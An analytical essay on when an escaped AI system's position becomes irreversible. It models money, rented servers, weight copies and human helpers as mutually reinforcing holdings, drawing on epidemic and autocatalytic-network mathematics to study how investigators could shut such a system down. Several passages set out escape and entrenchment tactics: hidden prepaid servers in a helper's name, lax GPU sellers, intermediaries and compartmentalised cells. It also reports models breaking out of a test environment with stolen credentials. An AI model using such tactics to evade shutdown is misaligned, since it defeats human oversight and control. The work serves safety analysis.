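# Redundant and mutually reinforcing AI holdings and the point of no return

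## What would make an AI system's position irreversible

A misaligned AI system pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. AI safety researchers ask what would happen if such a system began to act outside anyone's control, and whether people could stop it. The system would need computers to run on, money or stolen access to get them, and occasionally a person to sign a form or show a passport. People can take all of these away, and reversibility depends on whether the system can then get them back.

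### Four things and a fifth

Suppose an AI system has escaped from its developer. It has tens of thousands of dollars in a bank account and runs on servers rented from a cloud company. A file-hosting service stores a spare copy of its weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. Anyone with that file and suitable hardware can run the model. The system also has a human helper, who does odd jobs for it and thinks they come from a small software firm.

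Each of these is a *holding*, meaning anything an AI system controls or can call on that humans could in principle take away. The system's *position* is all its holdings at a given time, and doesn't include what it can do by skill alone. To *revoke* a holding is to take it away, for example by freezing the account, ending the rental or deleting the copy. To *reacquire* a holding is to regain it, or an equivalent, by using the holdings that remain.

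If an AI system has a bank account, rented servers, a stored copy of itself and a helper, and humans revoke any one of these, the system can use the other three to replace it. If the bank freezes the account, the system keeps running on servers that are paid for until the end of the month, earns money from freelance programming, and has the helper open an account at another bank. If the cloud company ends the rental instead, the helper spends the balance on machines elsewhere and loads the stored copy onto them.

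Suppose an AI system has a stored copy of itself, a helper, a bank balance and rented servers that it runs on. If humans revoke three of these, whether the system can recover depends on which one is left. A stored copy alone is a file that nobody loads, a helper alone gets no instructions, and a bank balance alone goes unspent. But if the servers are left, with two weeks of rental remaining, the system is still running and can earn money, make a new copy and look for a new helper. It recovers if two weeks is long enough.

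Finally, suppose investigators revoke all four holdings on the same afternoon and count the AI's position as zero. They don't know that in the spring the helper rented another server in the helper's own name, paid for a year in advance, and started a second copy on it. The second copy takes on paid work. Some months later it has a new bank balance, rented servers, a stored copy and somebody to run errands, all different from the ones the investigators took.

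An AI system's position is hard to undo when its holdings are redundant enough for some to survive a loss and mutually reinforcing enough for the survivors to rebuild. Holdings are *redundant* when they can stand in for one another, so that losing one does not stop the system, as when a second server covers for the first. They are *mutually reinforcing* when each helps to obtain the others, as when money rents servers and servers earn money. Neither property is enough alone. Ten prepaid servers with no income are redundant, but humans can switch them off one by one and the system cannot replace them. An account that pays for one server, which in turn earns money for the account, is mutually reinforcing, but removing either one ends both.

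### The claim

On this view, irreversibility is a property of the whole set of holdings that remains after revocation, not of any single holding. A position is irreversible if the system can use the holdings that humans will not actually revoke to reacquire the others faster than humans can keep revoking them. This threshold is much like the one for an epidemic, which grows only while each case leads to more than one other. The *point of no return* is the time after which humans can no longer undo the position without sacrifices they would not accept.

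No particular asset, such as a first copy outside the lab or a first million dollars, marks the point of no return. The same server can be trivial in one position and decisive in another. Size is also a poor guide, because a thousand servers funded from one account are easier to shut down than three that share nothing. A position is irreversible only if what remains after a cleanup can rebuild the rest. Investigators who remove everything except a stored file have probably still succeeded, as long as nobody ever runs it.

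### Why the date comes early

The idea that the decisive moment may pass unnoticed predates the recent incidents. In *The date of AI Takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) argued that people planning careers around forecasts of AI progress should focus on the day they lose the ability to reduce the risk by much. They tend instead to ask when AIs will be in charge, in the sense of giving orders and monopolising violence, and check that their plans pay off before then. But they could lose that ability years before any AI holds political power, or before conventional milestones such as world output doubling in four years. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Kokotajlo quotes, had made a similar point about existential risks in general. With a slow process like climate change, he said, the time to focus on is when action is still possible, since the harm itself may arrive much later.

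Kokotajlo gives three examples. In the first, a superhuman system is still confined to an isolated test environment, but nobody knows how to align it and rival developers are about to build and release their own. In the second, the economy is full of narrow AI systems that make so much money that politics can no longer slow them down. In the third, persuasion tools have damaged public reasoning so badly that no government will take the risk seriously.

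By this argument, the point of no return in the case above came in the spring, on the day the helper paid for the extra server. Nobody was hurt that day and nobody noticed, but from then on, revoking everything the investigators knew of would not have been enough.

But the argument supports only part of the claim about holdings. Kokotajlo's point of no return is the loss of human influence over AI risk as a whole, which is much wider than the power to freeze accounts and delete copies. In the example of the boxed system, the AI has no money, rented servers or helpers, yet it is still too late. So the essay is good support for the claim that options are lost before the visible event, but not for the idea that accumulated holdings cause the loss. Kokotajlo also allows that influence might decline over several years, and might already be declining. Gradual decline seems to fit holdings better.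 Each new server or account makes the position somewhat harder to undo, and the "date" is when undoing it would take more effort or sacrifice than people would accept.

### What makes a system hard to unplug

*Can't we just unplug it?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists six properties that make an AI system hard to switch off. It grew out of an AI safety researcher's visit to the British foreign ministry, where officials asked whether they could just unplug AI if it got too dangerous. The post covers only the mechanics and leaves aside why a system might resist.

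A system may gain power faster than people can react, which the post calls rapidity. People may fail to notice its power or its harmful ends (imperceptibility). It may have no single part whose loss would stop the whole system (robustness). Other valuable things may depend on it, so that removing it does damage and somebody will fight to keep it (dependence). It may have weapons, hacking ability, propaganda or legal protection to use against anyone who tries to remove it (defence). Or it may replicate and reinvest, growing exponentially until it runs out of resources (expansionism).

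Software engineers consider a single point of failure a serious design flaw, and they spend heavily to avoid one, even planning for someone pulling out the power cable. A system with many points of failure is harder to unplug because people have to find and keep track of every point, then disable them all. The post offers no remedy, and it predicts that developers will routinely build this kind of robustness into AI systems because customers want services that stay up.

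An AI system's holdings can be numerous and still fail together if they all depend on the same thing. For example, if five servers all draw on one account, that account is a single point of failure.

The post mentions repair and error correction but sets them aside as less relevant to literal unplugging. The claim about holdings gives repair a larger role. If irreversibility depends on what the remaining holdings can rebuild, repair is central, and redundancy only provides time for it. The post comes closer to this view in its discussion of expansionism, where it says that replicating systems are tough because they combine redundancy with repair, and that they are notoriously difficult to shut down.

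It also holds that enough of any one of the six can be sufficient. The claim about sets can accommodate this apparent counterexample, because the test subtracts only what humans will actually revoke. Suppose an AI system on a single known server schedules every operating theatre in a country. Humans could revoke that server in a minute but would not dare to, so it stays in the remainder. Dependence and defence make revoking a holding more difficult or damaging. Rapidity and imperceptibility reduce how much humans manage to revoke in time, while robustness and expansionism determine what the AI system can do afterwards with what remains.

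When the post appeared, its writer thought AI software could not yet make itself this robust. That judgement now looks dated. In October 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, warned that AI agents might soon spread by themselves through hijacked devices, including household ones. Such agents would be difficult to stop because, as quoted in Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026), "there's no centralised point to shut off". The same article quotes an expert who detected "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". A month earlier Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said an AI takeover of the internet was possibly six to twelve months away, but Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, found experts who doubted it was feasible at all.

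Only parts of the case have happened so far, and no system is publicly known to have had a position like the one it describes. *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models got out of a test environment in July 2026 and used stolen credentials to break into servers at Hugging Face, an AI startup. Stolen credentials are fully holdings, though they can be revoked. Vishal Misra, a computing professor quoted in the article, objects to the word "rogue" because the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" and security was very lax. He may be right, and his point bears on motive, but a working password gives the same access whatever the reason for using it. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) reports that AI systems have broken into other people's computers and broken out of their own confinement,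 but that full escape remains hypothetical.

### Irreversible for whom, and at what price

Official definitions of loss of control have begun to include cases where control could be regained, but only with great difficulty. In 2025, the International AI Safety Report, an assessment by a large international group of experts, described AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control" (quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, 2025). The 2026 edition says that regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) bases its emergency response scheme on that phrase, because a plan is useful if control can still be regained, while an irreversible loss of control can only be prevented.

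The scheme grades responses by the damage they do. Class 0 measures affect at most a single datacentre. Class 1 covers shutting down cloud regions and cutting or dividing networks. Class 2 means switching off power and industrial production, which would probably disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. It makes sense only if the alternative is worse than a near-certain catastrophe.

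The five-holding position is irreversible at Class 0 of this ladder, because the investigators cannot end a rental they have never heard of. It may be reversible at Class 1, because cutting the network isolates the hidden server without anyone having to find it, though it also isolates every other machine in the region. Gruetzemacher expects that such indiscriminate disruption may well be needed, because responders will not know which machines matter. A position can therefore be reversible by cutting off the internet but irreversible by any milder step, so calling it "irreversible" is incomplete without naming the step.

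Even shutting down the internet is less reliable than it sounds. In an analysis cited by Gruetzemacher, Vermeer, of the research organisation RAND, concludes that a complete global network shutdown would be particularly difficult. Gruetzemacher adds that under a partial shutdown, AI systems would probably keep spreading somewhere. An isolated server also still has the weights on it, and the copy resumes when the network comes back, so responders have to keep the measures in force until they have found the copies they missed. They could also leave the network off for good or replace all the hardware. Gruetzemacher thinks this would almost certainly work, but hardly anyone would choose it.

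People who do not know what they are facing also find it hard to agree on a response. In a RAND exercise, participants played the senior national security committee advising the US president during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. According to RAND's *Infinite Potential*, identifying who was behind the attack emerged as a key need for shaping the international response.

How quickly investigators act also affects whether an AI system's position can be reversed. If they seize the four known holdings one at a time, two weeks apart, the system may replace each one before they reach the next. If they seize all four in one afternoon, the system keeps only the holdings they did not know about.

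Whether an AI system's position is irreversible also depends on which humans are trying to reverse it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that whether humans are in control depends on which humans and at what level, and it warns against treating loss of control as a single yes-or-no event. A cloud company can end a server rental today but cannot freeze a bank account, and no government can lawfully order servers in another country to be shut down. There may be positions that none of these actors could reverse alone but that all of them could easily reverse together, if they can agree.

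The point of no return can therefore move. Gruetzemacher argues that food reserves, secure supplies of medicine and backup power would make a drastic shutdown less harmful, so leaders would be more willing to order one. These preparations would put the point of no return further off even if the AI system's holdings stayed the same.

### The rival view

Many people who worry about AI takeover would say that the number of holdings matters little. In one version of this view, a single decisive holding is enough, such as control of a weapon or a power grid. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the result a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so great that nobody else can successfully resist. In the other version, capability matters most, because a sufficiently skilled system could rebuild from any foothold. One running copy and an internet connection would be enough, so its other accounts and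 servers would matter little. Kokotajlo's boxed system fits this second version well.

Gruetzemacher's paper helps to separate the two views with a grid that scores hostile AI systems independently on capability and entrenchment. A very capable system that has just escaped and has no redundant infrastructure is in the paper's "self-exfiltration window": it is dangerous but still depends on machines that people can identify. The opposite corner of the grid contains a swarm of mediocre self-copying agents, spread across cloud servers and consumer devices, which people struggle to eradicate because there are so many of them. The grid is a set of definitions and proves nothing about real systems, but it shows where the views disagree. If holdings decide whether a position is irreversible, people can still stop the capable newcomer but not the swarm, though a swarm that survives may not have much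 power. If capability decides it, the swarm is a nuisance, and it is already too late to stop the newcomer by the time anyone looks.

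## When the remaining holdings can rebuild the rest

Whether an AI system's holdings or its capability determines the outcome depends on which holdings help to obtain which others, and on how many others each one helps to obtain before the system loses it. A simple model can represent both, using standard mathematics from epidemiology, probability theory and the chemistry of self-sustaining reactions. The model's numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for a real AI system.

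### Points and arrows

Draw each type of holding as a point, and draw an arrow wherever one type helps to obtain another. Money rents servers and servers earn money, so arrows run both ways between money and computing power. Servers also give new copies of the system somewhere to run, and a running copy can break into more machines. Without helpers, the picture looks like this:

money ⇄ computing power ⇄ copies

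The loops matter because, if the arrows never led back to where they started, each holding would lead to a limited number of others and the process would stop. For example, money can buy backup files, but files that nobody will ever load lead to no further holdings, however many there are.

Plain arrows don't show whether a step needs several things at once or just one of them. To open a bank account, for example, the system may need both a running copy to plan it and a person to pass the identity check that banks and cloud companies require of customers. Other steps need only one of several things, such as a helper's passport or a forged one.

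Chemists who study the origin of life have formalized this idea. Steel, Hordijk and Smith (2012), in *Minimal autocatalytic networks*, start from a "food set" of molecules that the environment supplies. Each reaction needs all of its ingredients and at least one catalyst, a substance that speeds up the reaction without being used up. A set of reactions is *autocatalytic* if the food set and the reactions' own products supply every ingredient and catalyst they need. Infection is also autocatalytic, since a virus in one person leads to more virus in others. Golnik, Gatter and colleagues (2026), in *Minimality in Reflexive and Stoichiometric Autocatalysis*, call it one of the most convincing examples.

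For an AI system, the food set is whatever anyone can get for free, such as free email accounts, public software and open-weight models. In a rental step, the money is an ingredient because it is used up. The running copy that places the order is a catalyst because it remains afterwards.

### Which remainders can rebuild

Suppose humans draw up an *inventory*, a list of everything the AI system holds, and then carry out a *sweep*, a coordinated attempt to revoke everything on it. What chemists call the closure of the remaining holdings consists of those holdings plus everything the system could obtain from them, either directly or by using what it obtained in earlier steps. The remaining holdings can rebuild the rest if their closure contains every type of holding the system had before the sweep.

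Steel and colleagues also describe a pruning procedure that runs quickly even on large networks. It starts with every possible step and removes those that lack an ingredient or a catalyst. Each removal may deprive other steps of something they need, so the procedure repeats until there is nothing more to remove. If any steps remain, they form the largest self-sustaining set.

A system might lose all its servers but still have a bank balance, a stored copy and a helper waiting for instructions. All three are useless without a running copy, and a copy can run only on a server. Each missing item could be supplied by a step on the list, but no step can happen first, so the pruning procedure removes them all. If one server is still running the system, the procedure keeps all the steps.

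Steel and colleagues point out that some chemical networks can sustain themselves once they exist but could never form from the food set alone. Living cells have the same limitation. In *Autocatalytic sets in E. coli metabolism*, Sousa, Hordijk and colleagues (2015) studied a common gut bacterium that makes its own ATP, the molecule that carries energy around the cell. They still had to include ATP in the food set, because the network cannot start without some. A running copy plays a similar part in an AI system's position. The position might sustain itself for years but be unable to recover from an hour with no copy running, unless a person loads the file.

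The chemical test assumes that the food never runs out, whereas a rented server may have two weeks left. The closure can therefore show that rebuilding is possible, but not that the system can rebuild before its remaining holdings expire.

### The smallest set of cuts

Investigators want to make the fewest cuts that leave nothing able to sustain itself. A cut makes a step impossible, for instance by getting every bank to refuse the helper. To choose the cuts, investigators can look for *irreducible* sets, which are self-sustaining sets with no smaller self-sustaining set inside them. Removing any step from an irreducible set stops it from sustaining itself, so the cuts work if and only if they remove at least one step from every irreducible set. A single cut can break several sets if they share that step.

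It is hard to know whether the list of irreducible sets is complete. Steel and colleagues proved a test for this, which involves removing one step from each set on the list. If the list is complete, nothing self-sustaining remains, whichever steps are chosen. If it is incomplete, at least one choice leaves a working set behind. Investigators who cut one step from every loop they know of may therefore miss a loop they have never seen, and would break it only by luck.

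Nobody can expect to list every irreducible set in a large network, since the number of sets can grow exponentially with the network's size. Steel and colleagues also showed that finding the smallest self-sustaining set is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast for every large network. Finding the fewest points whose removal breaks every loop in an arrow diagram is also NP-hard. Investigators could work out the cuts on paper for three or four types of holding, but the problem becomes difficult when they have to treat each of several thousand accounts and servers as a separate point.

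Still, stopping many loops does not always require many cuts. Golnik and colleagues found up to 5,000 minimal loops, which they call autocatalytic cores, inside a single irreducible set of roughly 50 reactions. By the definition above, one cut is enough to stop that set.

Steel and colleagues also report a result that is weak evidence for a sudden point of no return. They simulated random chemistries with 16,388 possible reactions and gradually raised the average number of reactions that each molecule catalyses. Below an average of about 1.2, they found no self-sustaining sets. Just above it, sets appeared in 6 of 1,000 simulated chemistries, and these were already large, with 1,222 reactions on average. If AI holdings behaved like this, a few new connections could turn a collection that cannot sustain itself into a big one that can. The evidence is weak because an AI system's holdings are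 not random, and one account and one server can already form a small loop.

### How many others each holding obtains

The next step is to assign numbers to the arrows. The *reproduction number* is how many new holdings an existing one leads to before the system loses it. The set of holdings can grow if this number is above one and dies out if it is below one.

Suppose each computing holding yields, on average, 0.5 money holdings and 0.6 copies before the system loses it. Each money holding yields 1.5 computing holdings, and each copy yields 1.2.

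| New holdings | From each computing holding | From each money holding | From each copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | 0 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Money | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Copies | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

Epidemiologists call a table like this a next-generation matrix and use it for diseases that pass between several kinds of host. In this table, 100 computing holdings yield 50 money holdings and 60 copies. The 50 money holdings then yield 75 computing holdings and the 60 copies yield 72, for a total of 147, so the original 100 have more than replaced themselves.

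If humans block the money loop, the same hundred lead only to the 72 that come through copies. If they block the copies loop instead, the hundred lead to 75. Either way, each round is smaller than the last, until nothing is left.

Each loop takes two steps, so its reproduction number per step is the square root of the product of the two steps' values. This is √(0.5 × 1.5) = √0.75 ≈ 0.87 for the money loop alone and √(0.6 × 1.2) = √0.72 ≈ 0.85 for the copies loop alone. Both are below 1, so each loop would die out by itself. Together the loops give √(0.75 + 0.72) = √1.47 ≈ 1.21, which is above 1, so the pair can persist.

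It is equally correct to skip the square root and say that each computing holding leads to 1.47 others. *Why the Spectral Radius?* (Brouwer, 2022) explains the choice using diseases that mosquitoes carry between people. Counting only new human infections gives the product of the two steps, and counting infected mosquitoes as well gives the square root of that product. The two figures are always on the same side of one, so either one can be used to tell whether the disease spreads.

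In larger networks, the reproduction number is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix, which is the factor by which each generation eventually multiplies. Brouwer gives the example of an outbreak in which each adult infects an average of 1.58 adults and 0.14 children, while each child infects 0.84 adults and 1.72 children. Whatever mix of people catches the disease first, later generations settle towards two adults for every child, and each generation becomes twice as large as the last because the largest eigenvalue is 2.

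Looking at one arrow at a time can mislead. In the money loop, each money holding yields 1.5 servers, but each server returns only half a money holding, so each money holding leads to only 0.75 of another. Brouwer describes an outbreak that dies out even though one type of case causes 1.2 new infections on average. A third of those infections are of another type, which never infects anyone of the original type.

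The way money is divided into holdings doesn't change the product around the loop. If one holding is an account with one month's rent in it, counting that account as two holdings of half the size would double the yield from computing to money and halve the yield from money to computing, so the product would still be 0.75.

A holding's yield depends on how fast it produces others and how long it lasts, so revoking it sooner lowers the yield. Suppose banks freeze accounts in half the time, so that each money holding yields only 0.75 computing holdings. The sum of the two products falls from 1.47 to about 1.10, and the position still grows, though slowly. If cloud companies instead halve the life of a server, both loops weaken, the sum falls to about 0.74, and the position dies out. Computing power is the better target in this example only because both loops include it.

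### Reinforcement and redundancy

Now suppose the system becomes twice as good at earning money and copying itself, so each computing holding yields 1.0 money holdings and 1.2 copies. The other yields stay the same, and the products rise to 1.5 and 1.44.

| Reproduction number | Weaker yields | Stronger yields |
|---|---|---|
| Both loops working | 1.21 | 1.71 |
| Money loop only | 0.87 | 1.22 |
| Copies loop only | 0.85 | 1.20 |

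With the weaker yields, the holdings are mutually reinforcing. The set is above one but neither loop is above one by itself, so cutting either loop ends the growth. With the stronger yields, the holdings are also redundant, because money and copies can substitute for each other as ways of getting computing power. Each loop is then above one by itself, so the AI's position still grows if humans cut only one.

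Partial cuts can be enough. With the weaker yields, reducing the strength of both loops by a third brings the sum down to 0.98, just under the threshold. Humans could also target computing power directly. Epidemiologists calculate the share of people who need immunity to stop a disease as one minus one over the reproduction number, and the same formula works here if the count covers only computing holdings. Humans would have to prevent about 32% of new computing holdings with the weaker yields and 66% with the stronger ones.

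A more capable AI system gets more from each account or server, which raises the yield on every arrow in the model. Capability alone decides the outcome only in the extreme case where yields are so high that almost any surviving holding can rebuild the rest. At lower yields, recovery also depends on what else is left.

Bovine tuberculosis in Great Britain, which passes between cattle and badgers, illustrates the distinction. Brooks-Pollock and Wood (2015), in *Eliminating bovine tuberculosis in cattle and badgers*, estimated that each infected cow directly infects about 0.94 other cattle, so cattle alone would not quite sustain the disease. In a version of their model where badgers cannot sustain the infection either and it rarely crosses between species, farmers can eradicate it by bringing this number below 0.975. If it crosses four times as readily in each direction, they have to bring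 the number below 0.6. If badgers can sustain the infection by themselves, controls on cattle may reduce it, but herds will keep catching it from badgers.

Brooks-Pollock and Wood could not tell for certain whether badgers sustain the disease alone. Even after decades of cattle testing and a large trial of badger culling, the evidence from high-incidence areas fitted both possibilities. Investigators facing an AI system would have much less evidence, so they could easily mistake redundancy for reinforcement and cut only one loop.

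Investigators could also pick the wrong loop. When neither of two species can sustain a disease alone, the one that spreads it less among its own members seems to spread it faster if the count includes infections that pass through the other species and back. Brooks-Pollock and Wood conclude that control should then target the species that spreads it more among its own members. By analogy, investigators who see an AI system's accounts multiply may blame the accounts when most of the growth comes from somewhere else.

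### What chance adds

A reproduction number is an average, and a few surviving holdings can do much better or worse than average. If a holding is equally likely to lead to 100 others or to none, the average is 50, but half of such holdings leave no successors. Mathematicians study this with *branching processes*, in which each individual independently produces a random number of successors. If the reproduction number is one or less, the line eventually dies out, unless every individual always has exactly one successor. Above one, the line may die out or keep growing.

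Suppose a sweep finds 99% of an AI system's 1,000 holdings and misses ten, each of which independently has an 80% chance of dying out along with any holdings it leads to. The position ends only if all ten die out, which has a probability of 0.8^10, or about 0.11. The sweep therefore has about an 89% chance of failing.

*Will an outbreak exceed available resources for control?* applies the same rule to diseases that arrive with several infected people at once. A major epidemic is avoided only if every line of infection dies out. In the simplest epidemic model, the probability that a single line dies out is one divided by the reproduction number. A probability of 0.8 therefore corresponds to a reproduction number of 1.25, only slightly higher than the 1.21 in the example above.

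A sweep's success depends more on how many holdings it misses than on the percentage it finds. A sweep that finds 99% of 100 holdings leaves one and succeeds four times out of five, but a sweep that finds 99% of 10,000 leaves a hundred and has practically no chance of success. Investigators would also have to estimate how many holdings they missed, which is itself hard.

The outcome also depends on which kind of holdings they missed. In *Modeling the effects of vector species composition and temperature*, a study of dengue fever, the chance that an outbreak dies out depends on whether a person or a mosquito starts it, and on the kind of mosquito. If the ten missed holdings are stored files that nobody is likely to load, each might have a 99% chance of dying out, and all ten would die out about 90% of the time. If they are prepaid servers running the system, each might have a 60% chance, and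 all ten would die out less than 1% of the time.

Humans don't have to rely on luck if they keep up enough pressure to hold the reproduction number below one. The surviving holdings then die out, though this can take a long time. According to *Towards the endgame and beyond*, a review of efforts to eliminate infectious diseases, elimination takes twice as long at a reproduction number of 0.75 as at 0.5, other things being equal. The review distinguishes eradication, a permanent reduction to zero worldwide, from control, which lasts only while the measures continue. An AI position that would grow back as soon as banks relaxed their checks is only controlled in this sense, and humans have not yet undone it.

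### Where the model breaks

The calculation for ten missed holdings assumes that their fates are independent. But copies of one model have the same weights, and they may share a flaw or a habit that makes them detectable. Engineers use the term *common-cause failure* when one event disables several components meant to back each other up. If there is an even chance that defenders find a weakness common to all ten and use it to remove them, the probability that the position ends rises from 0.11 to about 0.55. Shared causes can also help the system, since whatever hid ten holdings from the first search may hide all of them from the next.

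Shared dependence can be hard to see in advance. When Sousa and colleagues removed reactions from the bacterium's network one at a time, most removals made little difference, but a few eliminated most of the network. Removing the molecule PRPP shrinks the self-sustaining set by 1,377 reactions, even though PRPP catalyses only one reaction, whose product has seven other sources. The loss is this large because the cell also needs PRPP to make NADH, on which much of its metabolism depends. An AI system with eight ways of getting servers would likewise have a single point of failure if all eight needed the same email account.

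The model also assumes that each holding yields as much in a small position as in a large one. That may be wrong if copies of the system work together. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, model a population of AI agents that try to hack into computers and set up more agents there. If the agents work independently, whether the population can sustain itself depends on whether each agent replaces itself on average, not on how many agents there are. If they cooperate, a larger group succeeds more often, so there is a critical size below which the population shrinks. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect.

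In Crawley and Tanaka's example, attempts to add agents must succeed 20% of the time for additions to match losses. A group of 16 succeeds only 10% of the time, so it shrinks. The success rate rises slowly with group size and reaches 20% at about 463 agents, beyond which the population grows. On these figures, a sweep that reduced 1,000 agents to ten would have prevented recovery, because ten cooperating agents are far below the critical size. The previous calculation gave ten survivors an 89% chance of recovery because it treated them as self-sufficient, whereas in this example their success depends on how many remain.

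Neither is safe to rely on. Crawley and Tanaka note that more capable agents lower the critical size, so a group too small to recover this year might be able to next year. Their agents are also active systems, so a stored file does not count as an agent until somebody runs it.

The supply of poorly protected machines and careless banks is limited, and each one the AI system uses makes the next harder to find. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measured this effect among simulated AI agents that infect one another through shared memory. The reproduction number fell below one as the agents ran out of others to infect. A position with a reproduction number of 1.21 would not grow forever, then, but it could still level off at a size that humans find very hard to remove. Scarcity therefore limits how large the position gets more than whether it lasts. A few agents in the simulation did most of the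 spreading, so removing them would slow the spread far more than removing the same number at random, if defenders could identify them.

Defenders change the yields as they learn. A bank that has seen one fraudulent account will recognise the next sooner, and cloud companies can share warnings. Crawley and Tanaka assume the population loses a constant fraction of its agents, but they suggest letting that fraction rise with size, since a large population is easier to notice. Defenders' attention can also lapse. During Britain's foot-and-mouth epidemic of 2001, officials tested fewer cattle for tuberculosis, and infection among badgers roughly doubled. An AI system can adapt too, for example by moving to banks that check less, so a calculated reproduction number may be wrong two months later.

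The most basic difficulty is that nobody knows the real yields. Replication experiments such as those in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) measure how well AI systems copy themselves under test conditions, but not how long the copies would last with banks, cloud companies and police working against them. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) applies an epidemic threshold to harmful behaviour that passes from one AI session to another. Its data come from tasks chosen for the purpose, so they do not show how often such behaviour would start on its own in ordinary use. The evidence on cooperation is even thinner. Crawley and Tanaka point out that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, but its published results for groups of agents on cybersecurity tasks cover at most 16.

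## Money, computing power and helpers: how each brings in the others

Nobody knows the real yields, but there is evidence on the steps behind them. An AI system can buy computing power with money, earn money with computing power, use either to recruit helpers, and have the helpers open accounts that need a human identity. The evidence is uneven, because market analysts publish the price of computing power every week, while the best evidence on helpers comes from people whom no AI system had recruited.

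### Money into computing power

To rent a server, an AI system needs money, a running copy to place the order, and a seller who will accept it as a customer. It can then use the server's GPUs, the chips that run AI models, for as long as it pays.

Models could already place such orders in 2025. *RepliBench*, a set of tests the UK AI Security Institute published that year, divides self-replication into four abilities. A model must obtain its own weights, get copies running on new machines, obtain money or computing power, and keep its machines without coming back under human control. The tests comprise 86 tasks in 20 families. In one family, the model must sign up for an Amazon cloud account, including simulated email and text-message verification. In another, it must build a system for controlling a network of machines. The tests ran in sealed environments, with simulated payment processors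 and cloud companies where possible.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best of the seven models the Institute tested, according to the full *RepliBench* paper by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues. It scored over 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on the hardest versions of nine. A score is the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds, so a model that succeeds about once in fifteen tries gets roughly 50%. That standard is generous for stealing weights, where a single failure might raise the alarm, but reasonable for shopping, because a failed order does little harm and the buyer can try another company.

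Models did especially well with clearly defined interfaces. They could navigate cloud companies' websites, choose a machine of the right size and handle cryptocurrency. Price, supply and sellers' checks would therefore limit an AI system with money more than a lack of skill would.

An H100, an Nvidia GPU introduced in 2022, rented for $2.95 an hour on 28 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The newer H200 and B200 rented for $6.88 and $9.52, and the H200's price had risen 14.7% in a week. Quotes also vary between sellers. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives a median advertised rate of $3.53 for mid-October, compared with a transaction price of $2.74. An AI system in hiding would probably pay closer to the advertised rate, because negotiating would be hard for it.

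Money doesn't always buy computing power. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes how GPUs for rent by the hour sold out in early 2026, while customers who already had them refused to give them up. The price of a one-year H100 contract rose almost 40%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. The price history accompanying SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* shows hourly H100 rentals sold out from February to April, and longer contracts typically requiring a quarter of the price in advance. At the March price, the deposit for a one-year contract on a single H100 was about $5,000. An AI system that pays this deposit gets a server that may run unnoticed for months, but it loses the money if the seller finds out who the customer is.

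### Can humans block the purchases?

Contributors to online forums on AI safety disagree about this. Some think it is hard to stop an AI system from committing crimes but relatively easy to stop it from paying for computing power. A fraudster's victims can be anywhere, but a system that runs many copies has to deal with someone who owns a lot of advanced chips, and the more work it does, the easier it is to notice.

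Others point to the many GPUs that nobody tracks. These include gaming cards and datacentre chips, and many companies rent them out with hardly any identity check. One participant had rented 24 H100s the week before without any check. An AI system could also recruit people to buy chips in ordinary shops, use intermediaries to take delivery, or set up a fake AI startup to order in bulk. If the US and its allies began confiscating chips, other countries might keep looser rules, perhaps to attract AI researchers annoyed by the controls. The system could house its machines with datacentre operators who ask few questions, or in ordinary offices. It could also split itself into dozens or hundreds of cells that share as little as possible.

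The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Skeptics of a lockdown concede that it could keep rogue systems away from most of the world's GPUs. They don't claim that such a system could get even 5% of the supply, and they think its prospects would worsen as manufacturers handled new chips more carefully. They argue only that a rogue system of roughly human ability might be hard to shut down completely. A lockdown could work without reaching every seller if it made computing power too scarce and expensive for the system to replace what it lost.

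A lockdown would hinder large, capable systems far more than small ones. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a model with five terabytes of weights would need at least 63 of them. Companies usually rent H100s in eight-GPU machines, and eight of those would cost about $189 an hour at November prices. The machines must also exchange data constantly. By one rough estimate from the debate, a connection of one gigabyte a second would be only just fast enough for a ten-terabyte model spread over 20 machines. A small open-weight model can run on a single gaming card, and nobody would notice if that card were taken.

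### Computing power into money

An AI system can turn a running copy's time into money through paid work, sales, trading or crime. It also needs customers or victims, and a way to receive payment.

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites the Remote Labor Index as evidence of how well agents can do honest work. In this October 2025 benchmark, agents attempted freelance projects such as 3D animation, game development and architectural design, and even the leading agents succeeded on only about 2.5% of them. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so the figure is a poor guide to what one could earn today. The reasons for failure are more informative. Agents did well on narrow tasks such as writing code but often failed to deliver a complete piece of work, and the paper warns that small early errors build up over a long job.

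They also mention an agent that wrote and published over 2,000 blog posts by itself and earned about $200 within a week. That is about ten cents a post, or $1.19 an hour, which is less than it costs to rent one H100. But the agent may have needed much less than a whole GPU. Such comparisons are difficult because, as Qu and colleagues point out, researchers lack good benchmarks that measure an agent's revenue and running costs together.

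A large model can also do many tasks at once. If the $189-an-hour model above handled 100 tasks simultaneously, each would have to bring in only $1.89 an hour to cover the rent. The system would then need 100 paying tasks at all hours, and a business of that size is harder to hide.

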